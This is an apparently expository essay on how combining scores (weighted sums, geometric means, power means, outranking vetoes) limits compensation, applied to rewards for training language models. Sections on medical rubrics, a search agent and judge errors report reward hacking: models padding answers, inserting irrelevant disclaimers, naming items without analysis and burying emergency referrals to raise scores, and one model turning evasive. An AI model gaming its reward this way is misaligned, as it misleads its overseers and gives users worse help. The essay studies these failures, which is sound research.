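Environmental economists have a similar dispute about whether other kinds of wealth can replace nature. Under weak sustainability, a society must keep its total capital from falling, counting both natural capital, such as forests and fisheries, and built capital, such as roads and factories. Under strong sustainability, it must keep natural capital from falling, whatever happens to the rest. If natural capital falls from 100 to 70 while built capital rises from 100 to 140, the society passes the weak test but fails the strong one. The U.S. Department of Energy made the kind of trade that weak sustainability allows when it equated one percentage point of damage to the scenery with $1 million of cost.

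The premise that some losses can't be compensated is more convincing here than in the drug trial. Money can't bring back an extinct species, and a fishing fleet is useless without fish. But many losses of nature are smaller or reversible, and supporters of strong sustainability disagree about those. *A strong sustainability approach to development trajectories* (2022) starts by rejecting substitution, yet concedes that the definition of strong sustainability "remains however fuzzy" because people disagree about how far one kind of capital can replace another. It also treats the "good condition" that a society aims for as a social construct. For example, biologists can estimate how many trout a river could support, but people still have to decide the minimum acceptable number.

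Langhans and Lienert asked five river ecologists and a hydraulic engineer how much compensation to allow in judging the state of the Wigger, a Swiss river. The researchers explained the additive, multiplicative and minimum methods and let the experts choose one for each group of criteria. The experts chose the multiplicative method in 37 of 49 cases, the additive method in 12 and the minimum in none, so they usually rejected full compensation but always allowed some. Eight of the 12 additive choices came from the engineer, who used that method throughout.

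Six experts are a small sample, and they were comparing ecological criteria with each other. None had to weigh fish against money, the kind of trade-off on which weak and strong sustainability differ.

### Do people really refuse trade-offs?

One reply to the argument is that refusing all trade-offs amounts to giving a criterion infinite weight. Developers who won't accept any loss of safety for any gain in helpfulness would have to prefer a response that scores 90.1 on safety and 0 on everything else to R, which scores 90, 60 and 70. Few people would accept that. This reply doesn't work against developers who refuse only responses below some level, such as a safety score of 50, and accept trade-offs above it. (Outranking methods express a similar limit as a veto threshold.) These developers have the milder problem of explaining why the step from 50.1 to 49.9 matters so much more than the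 step from 50.3 to 50.1.

Psychologists have also questioned whether people mean it when they refuse to trade one value for another. In *Protected Values*, Baron and Spranca (1997) define protected values as those that resist trade-offs with other values, particularly economic ones. For example, many people think that no economic gain could justify clear-cutting an old-growth forest. Baron and Spranca propose that such values come from moral rules about actions, so people care about their own part in a transaction as well as its consequences. If so, a formula that scores only outcomes will leave out part of what these people care about, however little compensation it allows.

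Protected values are less rigid than they sound. In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, Baron and Leshner (2000) asked people to think of counterexamples to their own protected values, which had some effect on the values they expressed. People also resolved conflicts between two protected values much as they resolved conflicts between other values. *Protected Values, Range Effects, Guilt, and Tradeoff Difficulty in Moral Decision Making* concludes from such work that some protected values are exaggerated moral rules, perhaps because people haven't imagined cases in which breaking the rule would be acceptable.

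How researchers ask also affects whether people accept a trade-off. According to *What's bad is easy*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that people typically treat a trade-off as taboo when asked to express a value such as freedom in an unfamiliar unit such as dollars. People become more willing to accept greater harm for greater benefit once some harm is unavoidable.

This evidence weakens the premise but doesn't refute it. The counterexamples had only some effect, and people who give up a rule under questioning may have been right to hold it. But developers should probably test a statement like "we never trade away safety" against specific responses before building it into a reward. Any developer who has released a model has already accepted some risk of unsafe responses in exchange for its usefulness.

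### Steep value functions

A more technical reply is that an additive score can strongly penalize bad outcomes if its value functions, which convert performance into scores, are steep at the bottom. If the developers triple the penalty for each point of safety below 50, P's safety score of 20 becomes 50 − 3 × 30, or −40, and its total falls from 78.5 to 66.5. Q and R keep their totals of 73.5 and 69.0, so P is now last.

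The developers could go further and deduct more than 80 points for falling below 50. Helpfulness and accuracy can contribute at most 80 points to the total, so no response below 50 could then beat a response above it, even without an infinite weight. So not every additive score lets gains make up for any loss, though those with straight-line scales do.

The river experts support this reply as well as the argument it answers. Of the 74 continuous value functions they gave, 81% were not straight lines. The geometric mean is also closer to an additive score than it looks, because

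ln(v₁^w₁ × v₂^w₂ × … × vₙ^wₙ) = Σ wᵢ ln(vᵢ)

Because taking logarithms doesn't change the order of the options, ranking them by the geometric mean is the same as ranking them by an additive score whose value functions are logarithms. These functions are steep near zero and flatten as scores rise. Much of the dispute about whether to add or multiply scores is therefore about the shape of the scales.

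Value functions can also be too flat at the bottom. *Including Quantitative Benefit‐Risk Assessment in Seamless Phase 2/3 Designs With Dose Selection* describes an additive score for drug trials in which values stop at 0 once performance falls below a lower limit, so further harm doesn't lower the score. But in the London cancer appraisal, scores could fall below zero. If the scale for severe adverse events had stopped at 0, aflibercept's total would have been 41.8, only half a point behind panitumumab, instead of 14.4.

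### From the sum to the minimum

The additive score, the geometric mean and the minimum all belong to a family called power means:

M = (Σ wᵢvᵢᵖ)^(1/p)

When p is 1, this is the additive score. As p approaches 0 it becomes the weighted geometric mean, and as p falls toward minus infinity it becomes the minimum. Lower values of p allow less compensation. For the three responses, with the original weights, the results are:

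| p | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (additive score) | 78.5 | 73.5 | 69.0 |
| 0.5 | 74.2 | 73.4 | 68.6 |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 68.4 | 73.4 | 68.1 |
| −1 | 53.8 | 73.3 | 67.4 |
| −∞ (minimum) | 20 | 70 | 60 |

Q's combined score barely changes until the last row because its three scores are similar. P still wins when p is 0.5, and under the geometric mean it stays slightly ahead of R despite its safety score of 20. Developers who think a response with such a low safety score should never do well would find the geometric mean too lenient, because although any score of 0 makes the result 0, a score of 20 doesn't bring it close to 0.

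In a geometric mean, the exchange rate depends on the response. For P, one more point of helpfulness makes up for losing about 0.5 points of safety. For R, which is much safer and less helpful, it makes up for losing 3.75 points. In the additive score, the rate is 2.5 for both.

The minimum penalizes P much more, but it doesn't prioritize safety. R's lowest score is for helpfulness, so its safety score could fall from 90 to 60 without changing its result. The minimum also ignores the weights, so the developers have to make sure that a 60 on helpfulness is as bad as a 60 on safety.

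The choice also changes which responses training would encourage. With the geometric mean as the reward, GRPO would give Q an advantage of +1.41, P −0.64 and R −0.77, so it would discourage R, the safest response, slightly more than P, the least safe. With the minimum as the reward, it would encourage Q (+0.93) and R (+0.46) and discourage P (−1.39).

### An option that no weights can select

A weighted sum can also make it impossible for a balanced response to rank first, even when no single score is intolerable. Suppose the developers care only about helpfulness and safety. One response scores 100 on helpfulness and 0 on safety, another scores 0 and 100, and a third scores 45 on both. If helpfulness has weight w and safety has weight 1 − w, the totals are 100w, 100(1 − w) and 45. At least one of the weights must be 0.5 or more, so one of the lopsided responses always scores at least 50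 and beats the balanced one, although many people would choose the balanced response over a dangerous answer and a useless one.

The geometric mean and the minimum are both 0 for the lopsided responses and 45 for the balanced one. A power mean with p = 0.5 is also highest for the balanced response, as long as neither weight is above 0.67.

The problem arises because the balanced response lies below the straight line between the other two, which passes through (50, 50). If it scored 55 on both criteria, a weighted sum would select it, but only if the helpfulness weight were between 0.45 and 0.55. Developers who changed the weights to fix a lopsided model might therefore see it jump from one extreme to the other.

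### Rewards that limit compensation

AI researchers have tested several rewards that limit compensation. An early one came from Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*. They wanted responses to be good on every criterion at once, a logical AND. They called a response good on a criterion if people would prefer it to a reference response. In the usual model of preferences, the probability of this is σ(rᵢ − rᵢ(ref)), where rᵢ is the reward model's score, rᵢ(ref) is the reference response's score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If the judgments on different criteria are statistically independent for a given response, the probability that it is good on all of them is the product of these probabilities. The reward is the logarithm of that product:

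R = Σ ln σ(rᵢ − rᵢ(ref))

Their example shows how this differs from adding the raw scores. One response has a 90% chance of being good on each of two criteria. Another has a 45% chance on one and a 99% chance on the other. The two responses have the same total raw score, but the chance of being good on both criteria is 81% for the first and about 45% for the second.

Each term in this reward is at most 0, which limits how much a very good score on one criterion can offset a bad score on another. But each term is almost linear far below the reference, so when a response is far below the reference on both criteria, the reward behaves much like an ordinary sum.

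Wang and colleagues trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 to be helpful and harmless. They compared their reward with weighted sums of the raw scores, trying nine weights and reporting the best. Their reward did better however strongly they penalized the model for moving away from its starting point. It also did better when they skipped training and instead generated up to 191 responses and picked the one with the highest reward. This suggests that the way of combining scores helped, since there was no training that could have exploited the reward. The measure of success somewhat favored their method, because a response won only if it beat the starting model's median on both criteria.

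Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, borrowed from economics the idea that each extra unit of a good is worth less than the one before. They transform a reward r around a threshold τ before adding it to the others:

- above τ: ((r − τ + 1)^(1−γ) − 1)/(1 − γ), or ln(r − τ + 1) when γ = 1
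- at or below τ: β(r − τ)

A higher γ makes further gains above the threshold τ count for less, and a higher β makes shortfalls count for more. The values chosen after a search were γ = 1, β = 2 and τ = 0, and only the harmlessness reward was transformed. With these values, a point gained just above the threshold is worth half as much as one gained just below it.

They trained Gemma 2B, a small Google model, once with this reward and once with a plain sum, and had a larger model compare the responses. On harmlessness, 55% of the comparisons were ties, and the model trained with this reward won 75% of the rest, which means it won about 34% of all comparisons and lost 11%. On helpfulness, it won 52% of the comparisons that weren't ties. The model trained on the plain sum had learned to raise its harmlessness score by adding irrelevant disclaimers, including a medical one in reply to a question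 about food and culture.

It is less clear that the curve caused the improvement. With γ set to 0, which leaves a straight line on each side of the threshold, the win rates were 65% for harmlessness and 60% for helpfulness, so the average hardly changed. With β set to 1, the model became evasive and its win rate on helpfulness fell to 7%. The formula doesn't explain this, because at that setting harmlessness never counts for more than it does in the plain sum. Maura-Rivero and colleagues acknowledge that the method is sensitive to its settings. They didn't compare it with a plain sum that weighted harmlessness more heavily, which might have achieved some of the same gains.

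*Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025) uses the power mean with p at or below 1. The goal is for the power mean of the model's average rewards to reach a level c. The method blends the outputs of separate models, each trained on one objective, using a set of weights. It then measures the blend's average rewards, finds the nearest point that meets the target, and shifts the weights toward the objectives that fall short for the next round. Each round uses an ordinary weighted sum.

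They tested this with Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, using seven rounds and p at 0.5. For harmlessness and helpfulness, the new method's blend ended up 0.015 to 0.229 from the target, depending on the weights. The better of two methods based on fixed sums was 0.078 to 1.137 away, and the new method was closer with all five sets of weights. For harmlessness and humor, the new method was closest with four of the five, in two cases by 0.003 or less. The comparison gives the new method an advantage, since the fixed-sum methods weren't designed to reach that target.

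Using the power mean directly as a training reward worked badly. The distances were 0.555 to 1.526 for helpfulness and larger for humor. A power mean with p at 0.5 can't handle negative rewards, so Xiong and Singh replaced them with 0. They suggest that this left the model with nothing to learn from, because making a very bad response slightly less bad didn't change its reward.

They also compared their method with an existing one that maximizes the worst reward. By their own standard, the method with the higher minimum reward is better. Theirs had the higher minimum for harmlessness and helpfulness (0.034 against −0.135) but the lower one for harmlessness and humor (1.097 against 1.146).

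Xiong and Singh apply the power mean to a model's average rewards, whereas the other two methods transform the rewards of each response. Their method can therefore rank a model with unbalanced responses above one with balanced responses. A model whose responses score (100, 0) half the time and (0, 100) the other half averages 50 on both criteria. Every power mean of those averages is 50, so this model beats one that always scores (45, 45), even though each of its users gets either a dangerous answer or a useless one. Applying the geometric mean to each response would give the first model 0 every time and the second 45. A release score has the same weakness if developers calculate it from average test results, whichever formula they use.

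## What compensation does to a trained language model

An appraisal ranks a fixed list of options, whereas training searches for new ones that score well. If a committee has only Q and R to choose from, the additive score puts Q first, and few people would object. The same weights would give 80 points, more than P, Q or R gets, to a response that scored 100 on helpfulness and accuracy and 0 on safety. This does the committee no harm, because no such response is on its list. But a model in training keeps writing new responses, and whenever one comes a little closer to that combination of scores and outscores the rest of its group, GRPO makes similar responses more likely.

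A response that scored 100 on all three criteria would earn even more, so the loophole matters only when safety is hard to combine with the other two. Holmström and Milgrom described an economic version of this problem in 1991, showing that agents shift their effort toward the tasks that others can measure. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies their result to AI.

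*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) proves a more extreme version of this. Suppose limited resources constrain all the attributes of the world that people care about, and the reward rises with some of them but omits others. If optimization settles anywhere, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value, because any resources still spent on it could raise a rewarded attribute instead. The proof covers any continuous reward that rises with each attribute it includes, so using a geometric mean instead of a sum doesn't prevent this. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) derives conditions under which optimizing a reward can be catastrophic even when it includes every attribute people care about.

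### Why the cheapest criteria win

Let pᵢ be the probability that a response meets criterion i. If the reward is a weighted sum of yes-or-no verdicts, its expected value is

E[R] = Σ wᵢpᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Increasing pᵢ adds to the reward at the fixed rate wᵢ/Σwᵢ, however hard criterion i is to meet. When weights are similar, the model therefore gains most by meeting the easiest criteria it doesn't yet meet.

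Suppose a medical rubric has ten equally weighted criteria. The model reminds patients to drink water in 10% of its responses and correctly judges whether they need emergency care in 10%. Including the reminder in 90% of responses is easy and raises the expected reward by 0.08. Getting the emergency decision right in 20% of responses is much harder and raises it by 0.01.

These two criteria could instead form a group with a third, which the model meets 80% of the time, so that the model receives the group's share of the reward (0.3) only when it meets all three. If the criteria are independent, the reminder then adds only 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.8, or about 0.02. Once the model routinely gives the reminder, the same improvement in the emergency decision also adds about 0.02, twice as much as under the sum.

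This arithmetic explains why a model would neglect the hard criterion, but not why it would get worse at it. It would get worse only if earning the easy points also did damage that the reward doesn't count, for example by burying the important advice under reminders.

### Higher scores, worse answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured both effects in medicine. The researchers used 300 steps of GRPO to train Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, two small open models from Alibaba. A judge model checked each response against a checklist, typically of 20 to 30 criteria, and the reward was the weighted sum of the scores on those criteria.

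They then tested the models on HealthBench, OpenAI's set of medical conversations, using two scores. Coverage is the score on the detailed criteria written for each conversation, which resemble the training checklists. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians agreed on and that the researchers kept out of training. These cover whether the response gets the main decision right for this user, for instance whether it states an emergency referral clearly.

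In the 4B model, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In the larger model, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. Most of the drop came early. When the researchers retrained the 4B model and tested it every 50 steps, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 by the first test and ended at 23.8.

The trained 4B model's answers averaged 11,700 characters, up from 3,000. The full text of one test prompt was "My baby has a fever." The model answered in 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was to avoid a referral so wordy that it distracts the user from seeking care.

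Language models did all the judging, which is a weakness. The main judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, agreed with physicians' verdicts almost as well as physicians agreed with each other (0.62 against 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement), but it did much worse than physicians on complex responses. The size of the fall also depends on the judge, and was 8 points instead of 28 when the judge was a model from the same family as the training judge. But judges that saw no rubric also preferred the untrained model's answers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose them in 66% of the comparisons with a clear winner and GPT-5.6-luna in 94%, so the physicians' criteria alone don't explain the fall.

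### Changing how the criteria combine

The researchers then changed one part of the training at a time. Their own method, ProRubric, sorts the checklist into two to five groups, such as recognizing an emergency or planning tests, and rewrites each group as a short description. The judge gives a group credit only if the response meets all of it. These are the results for the 4B model, averaged over three training runs except for the untrained model:

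| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Sum, with important criteria reweighted | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Sum, with a lower length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Same criteria, grouped so that all must hold | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one holistic score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
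| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric, with graded credit for each group | 36.3 | 35.1 | 11,500 |
| ProRubric, with everything in one group | 36.9 | 33.5 | 9,600 |

Most of the advice on weights would suggest reweighting the criteria. The researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, set duplicates and formatting items to zero, and penalized responses for needless tests, but appropriateness didn't improve. This was only one set of weights, so others might work, though tripling is a substantial change. Cutting the answers' length by 42% barely helped either, so the problem isn't simply that the judge marks down long answers.

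Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the loss, and using a single holistic score recovered slightly more. The pattern was the same at 8B, with 29.5 for the sum, 45.8 for ProRubric and 47.6 for the holistic score.

These results are good evidence against scoring each criterion separately and adding up the verdicts, but weaker evidence that compensation is the cause. A reward from a judge that gives one score from 1 to 10 did as well as ProRubric, even though such a judge can still let good points offset bad ones. Partial credit for a partly met group also did as well as all-or-nothing credit, which the researchers don't claim is better.

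The grouped versions also changed the judge's task. The judge reads several criteria together and returns one verdict, instead of giving separate verdicts that the computer multiplies. This may help the judge detect padding or a buried referral that it would miss when checking the criteria one by one.

Every version in the table also scored far below the untrained model on appropriateness. The researchers point out that the untrained model gives cautious answers that miss most of the detailed requirements, so ProRubric offers a better trade-off than the sum but doesn't improve on everything. They attribute the remaining loss to compensation between groups, since ProRubric still adds the groups' scores together. But the version with only one group has no separate group scores to add, and it scored 36.9, so something else must account for much of the remaining 17 points.

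With the summed reward, adding a penalty for moving away from the starting model (a KL penalty) brought appropriateness back to 49.3. But coverage then rose only to 28.4, so the model had mostly stopped learning.

Ordinary fine-tuning trained the same 4B model to imitate published responses, each the best of six by rubric score. Appropriateness rose to 66.3, and coverage matched ProRubric's. The rubric seems to have been safe to use here for ranking a short list of six responses. The comparison isn't clean, because the model also learned whatever else was good about the responses it imitated. Its accuracy on a medical exam fell from 65.2% to 59.5%, while ProRubric kept it at 65.1%.

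### Finding the loophole before training

The researchers could see much of the problem in the reward itself. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical prompts and recorded how each edit changed the reward, in points out of 100:

| Edit | Weighted sum | Same criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a specific item without analyzing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
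| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

When the criterion scores are summed, an answer could drop its key recommendation, name one extra item and score about six points higher. A typical medical checklist has around 30 criteria, so an average criterion is worth three or four points, and an omission lowers the score only slightly even when the grader catches it. Including a needless test doesn't lower the score at all, because no criterion forbids it.

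ProRubric penalizes the needless test through failure clauses, which are sentences in each group's description that say what makes the whole group fail. For a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, ProRubric turned 32 criteria into four groups. The emergency group fails if the answer presents the situation as non-urgent, and the diagnosis group fails if the answer offers only harmless explanations. Nothing else in the group can cancel such a failure, whereas under a sum the model could make up for a deduction by adding more material.

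The clauses' effect on training is uncertain. Without them, appropriateness was 34.5 instead of 36.8, a difference smaller than the spread between ProRubric's own training runs (34.5 to 39.8). The researchers also removed only sentences that matched explicit failure wording, so some of the clauses' meaning probably remained.

Deleting the key recommendation lowers the reward only slightly under all three schemes, including ProRubric. One likely reason is that many groups had already failed in the untrained model's answers, so the deletion couldn't lower their scores further. All-or-nothing credit therefore protects the main point better in good answers than in mediocre ones.

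Developers could run this kind of test on any rubric before they spend money on training. It resembles the sensitivity checks in MCDA, except that it varies the options instead of the weights.

### Science, dialogue and writing

The researchers trained separate models for three other domains. They scored appropriateness there, and again in medicine, on four general criteria: whether a response answers the main request first, fits the user's situation, avoids padding, and separates supported claims from uncertain ones. The table shows how training changed that score and how much the sum rewarded two edits to untrained answers:

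| Domain | Change after training on the sum | Change after training on ProRubric | Sum's reward for naming an item | Sum's reward for adding unrequested substance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 | +7.3 | +22.7 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 | −0.8 | +10.8 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 | +2.4 | +17.9 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 | +1.3 | +18.9 |

Medicine had both the largest reward for naming items and the largest fall. In science, the criteria require things like a derivation, which a model can't supply just by inserting a term, and 195 of the 300 naming edits left the reward unchanged. The science model's appropriateness still fell, apparently because it added correct material that nobody had asked for.

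The writing domain doesn't fit this account. The sum rewarded unrequested substance there almost as much as in medicine, and adding such substance made answers fail the padding criterion more often than in any other domain. Yet training on the sum improved the writing model. The researchers haven't settled why, but suggest that writing models may integrate new material instead of appending it. The domains also differ in their rubrics, with 7.5 criteria per question in science and about 30 in the others, so comparing four domains can't separate the effect of the rubric from that of the task.

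How the criteria were combined also mattered less in science than in dialogue. In science, ProRubric scored 7.5 points higher than the sum, while grouping the original criteria, scoring them holistically or rewriting each one separately gained at most 3.2 points. In dialogue, grouping the original criteria worked about as well as ProRubric.

It's also debatable whether the science and dialogue models got worse. When judging without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained science model in 262 of 300 comparisons, while GPT-5.6-luna usually preferred the untrained one. Both judges preferred the trained model more often than not in dialogue and writing. A fall in appropriateness can mean that a judge penalizes padding more than it rewards completeness. The sum may even be the better reward when breadth is the goal. ProRubric scored slightly lower than the sum on ResearchQA, which tests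 how fully a model covers a research topic.

### A search agent that stopped finding answers

*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes a similar failure outside medicine. Verma trained a small model to answer questions by searching for information. The reward added up five components: points for a correct answer, points for an answer grounded in the retrieved text, and penalties for too many searches, repeated searches and badly formed commands. The model could avoid the penalties and collect the grounding points even if its answer was wrong.

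After 500 training steps, the model gave exactly the right answer to about 26.8% of held-out questions. After 1,000 steps this fell to about 19.9%, although the training reward had risen to around 0.50 and the grounding score was about 88%. Later in training, the responses became too long and the model broke down. Doubling the length limit didn't prevent another breakdown, and Verma concluded that the problem was the reward's structure, not its weights.

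This case is informative because the reward included what mattered most, correctness, and measured it against known answers. But it's one practitioner's account of a training process that was also unstable in other ways. Verma argues that reweighting would only move the problem but doesn't report testing different weights.

*FACES* (2026) gives an idea of how often a sum rewards a bad response. It scored emotional-support responses on five dimensions and called a response a critical failure if it was in the bottom quarter on strategy or outcome. With a linear sum, a critical failure received the highest advantage in 14.9% of 369 prompt groups.

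### Rival explanations

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* reported a similar reversal earlier in 2026 and attributed it to incomplete rubrics. In its medical experiment with an accurate training judge, judges using the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On scales from 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

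About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% penalized errors or unwanted content. It is easier to list the facts a good answer should contain than all the ways it could mislead. On this view, the solution is to add the missing penalties and keep the sum. The researchers say their evidence is correlational and suggest reweighting the categories or adding negative criteria as next experiments. *RubricArmor* (2026) takes a related approach by repairing defects in a rubric before training starts.

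*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* includes a version of the experiment they asked for. Its researchers added one criterion to every checklist: the response should answer the question, stay in scope and suit the user. Under the sum, appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much as it did from grouping the original criteria. Under ProRubric, it rose from 36.8 to 43.1. Together, the added criterion and ProRubric raised appropriateness by 17.1 points, close to the 19.0 expected if their separate effects added up. This suggests that missing criteria and the way criteria combine are largely separate problems.

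The added criterion had some advantages, however. It required nearly the same thing as the physicians' test criteria, and it had the same weight as an average ProRubric group, which made it 20% of the total on a checklist with four groups. But the training judge applied it badly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reviewed a sample of cases in which that judge had failed the untrained model's answers on this criterion, and found that 52% of the failures were unwarranted.

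Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, offer a third explanation, that a sum gives credit for criteria whose prerequisites the response hasn't met. For example, a response might earn points for using evidence well when the evidence is false. It should never have received those points. In compensation, the response has earned its points, and the objection is that they offset a failure elsewhere, as when useful advice about drinking water makes up for missing an emergency.

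Their method, GEAR, maps which criteria depend on which others and reduces credit along those links. If the judge's score for criterion i is pᵢ, the adjusted score is

qᵢ = pᵢ × Π [qⱼ + (1 − qⱼ)λⱼᵢ]

The product covers every prerequisite j, and λⱼᵢ is the share of credit a response keeps if it fails that prerequisite. This share is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite and 0.2 for a strong one. If a response certainly fails one strong prerequisite, a score of 0.9 falls to 0.18.

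With Qwen2.5-7B, GEAR raised the average score on three benchmarks from 66.4 to 72.6, and the gain with a Llama model was similar. On the medical benchmark, GEAR scored 62.9, compared with 56.7 for the plain sum and 55.8 for a map with randomly shuffled links, so it matters which criteria are linked. Writing the prerequisites into the criteria while keeping the sum achieved a little over half of GEAR's gain, so the wording and the combination are again both partly responsible.

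Most of these scores come from rubrics, and in the ProRubric study rubric scores rose while answers got worse. Human evaluators preferred GEAR's responses to those of the model trained on the sum in 73% of comparisons, excluding ties, but Lv and colleagues didn't test whether evaluators also preferred GEAR's responses to the untrained model's.

The judge may also be at fault. *MetaRubric* took responses that a judge had credited with meeting a criterion and deleted everything the criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reproduced reward hacking by building known biases into a judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) defines reward hacking as catering to the training judge's preferences, and measures it by the gap between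 that judge's scores and a stronger judge's.

A better judge helps but isn't enough. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a panel of stronger models unanimously rejected 65% of the medical criteria that a weak judge had newly credited late in training, but only 15% to 21% of those that a strong judge had. The model trained with the strong judge still lost to its untrained version on 78.4% of prompts.

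Judges can also distort a sum without getting any verdict wrong. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied judges that express confidence as a continuous score. If a judge separates passes from fails by 30 points on one criterion and by 10 on another, the first has three times the influence even when the weights are equal. On one dataset, rescaling the scores to remove this imbalance reduced the share of response groups ranked entirely correctly from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because it also magnified the judge's errors on criteria where it was least decisive.

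### Telling the explanations apart

The most direct test of compensation would calculate both rewards from the same verdicts. The judge would give a separate verdict on every criterion. One reward would add the verdicts, and the other would require every verdict in a group to be a pass. If the grouped reward still produced more appropriate answers, the cause would have to be how the verdicts were combined. If the advantage disappeared, ProRubric's gains probably came from having the judge read several criteria together.

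Testing random groups of criteria would help distinguish compensation from unmet prerequisites. Grouping any criteria makes easy points earned in isolation less valuable, so if compensation is the main problem, random groups should recover much of the loss. If prerequisites are the main problem, only groups of related criteria should help. The existing evidence conflicts. Random links didn't help in Lv and colleagues' study, but ProRubric did as well on appropriateness with everything in one group as with carefully chosen groups. The two studies measured different outcomes, so someone would need to run both versions on the same test.

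Researchers could test the incomplete-rubric explanation fairly by adding penalties for some faults, such as false claims, and then measuring others, such as buried advice, so that the model isn't trained on the test. They could also repeat each experiment with a weak and a strong training judge. The ProRubric study used several judges for evaluation, but its training rewards all came from one model, Doubao-mini. On 44% to 46% of all the physicians' criteria, a judge from the same family as Doubao-mini passed the answers of the model trained on the sum while DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed them, compared with 27.5% for the untrained model's answers.

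## Outranking and veto thresholds in decision analysis

Steep value functions, geometric means and minimums all limit compensation by changing how a total is calculated. Outranking methods instead compare options two at a time, without calculating a total, and check whether there is a strong enough case that one is at least as good as the other.

*Electre Methods* (Figueira, Mousseau and Roy, 2005) traces the idea to 1965, when a team at the consultancy SEMA was helping firms choose new activities. The team's method used a weighted sum, and SEMA's engineers noticed serious drawbacks in it. They consulted Bernard Roy, who devised ELECTRE that year. It was the first of a family of methods and is now called ELECTRE I.

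A later survey, *ELECTRE Methods: Main Features and Recent Developments* (Figueira, Greco and colleagues, 2010), shows what bothers outranking researchers about sums. Two options have scores from 0 to 10 on four equally weighted criteria:

| Option | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Criterion 4 | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.5 | 9.5 | 8.1 | 5.4 | 8.125 |
| B | 8.3 | 8.3 | 7.3 | 8.5 | 8.100 |

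A wins because its small leads on three criteria offset a 3.1-point deficit on criterion 4. B would have won if it had scored 7.5 instead of 7.3 on criterion 3, a difference few people could defend in a judgment like this. An analyst could reasonably treat 8.125 and 8.100 as a tie, but a tie would still hide how much worse A is on criterion 4.

### Thresholds, concordance and discordance

ELECTRE methods deal with small and large differences separately, using up to three thresholds on each criterion. The indifference threshold q is the largest difference that doesn't matter. The preference threshold p is the difference beyond which one option is definitely better on that criterion. The veto threshold v is the size of a loss that blocks an outranking claim, however well the option does on the other criteria.

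Concordance is the total weight of the criteria that support the claim "a is at least as good as b":

c(a, b) = Σ φⱼwⱼ

The weights add up to 1, and φⱼ is the share of its weight that criterion j contributes. It is 1 if a is better than b or loses by no more than q, and 0 if a loses by more than p. In between, it falls in a straight line:

φⱼ = (pⱼ − loss) / (pⱼ − qⱼ)

One option outranks another if concordance reaches a chosen level s and no criterion vetoes the claim. Discordance is how strongly a single criterion counts against the claim. In the simplest methods, it is all-or-nothing.

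Figueira, Greco and colleagues set q at 1 and p at 2 on every criterion. Three criteria support A, so its concordance over B is 0.75. B loses by 1.2 on criteria 1 and 2, so each contributes 0.8 of its weight to B's concordance over A. B's loss on criterion 3 is too small to count against it. B's concordance over A is therefore 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.9 (the survey prints 0.8, apparently an addition error). If s is 0.8, B outranks A and A doesn't outrank B, whereas the sum ranks A above B. Moving B's third score up or down by 0.2 changes nothing.

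A veto threshold of 3 prevents A from outranking the other option at any concordance level, because A loses by 3.1 on criterion 4. But the veto also makes the result sensitive to small changes in A's score on that criterion. If A had scored 5.5 instead of 5.4, the veto wouldn't apply, and with s at 0.7 the two options would count as equally good.

### P, Q and R

The same steps work for the three responses. Suppose the weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 are now votes, s is 0.7, any difference counts, and safety has a veto threshold of 40:

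| Claim | Criteria in favor | Concordance | Loss on safety | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P is at least as good as Q | Helpfulness, accuracy | 0.8 | 60 | Blocked by the veto |
| Q is at least as good as P | Safety | 0.2 | None | Too little support |
| P is at least as good as R | Helpfulness, accuracy | 0.8 | 70 | Blocked by the veto |
| R is at least as good as P | Safety | 0.2 | None | Too little support |
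| Q is at least as good as R | Helpfulness, accuracy | 0.8 | 10 | Holds |
| R is at least as good as Q | Safety | 0.2 | None | Too little support |

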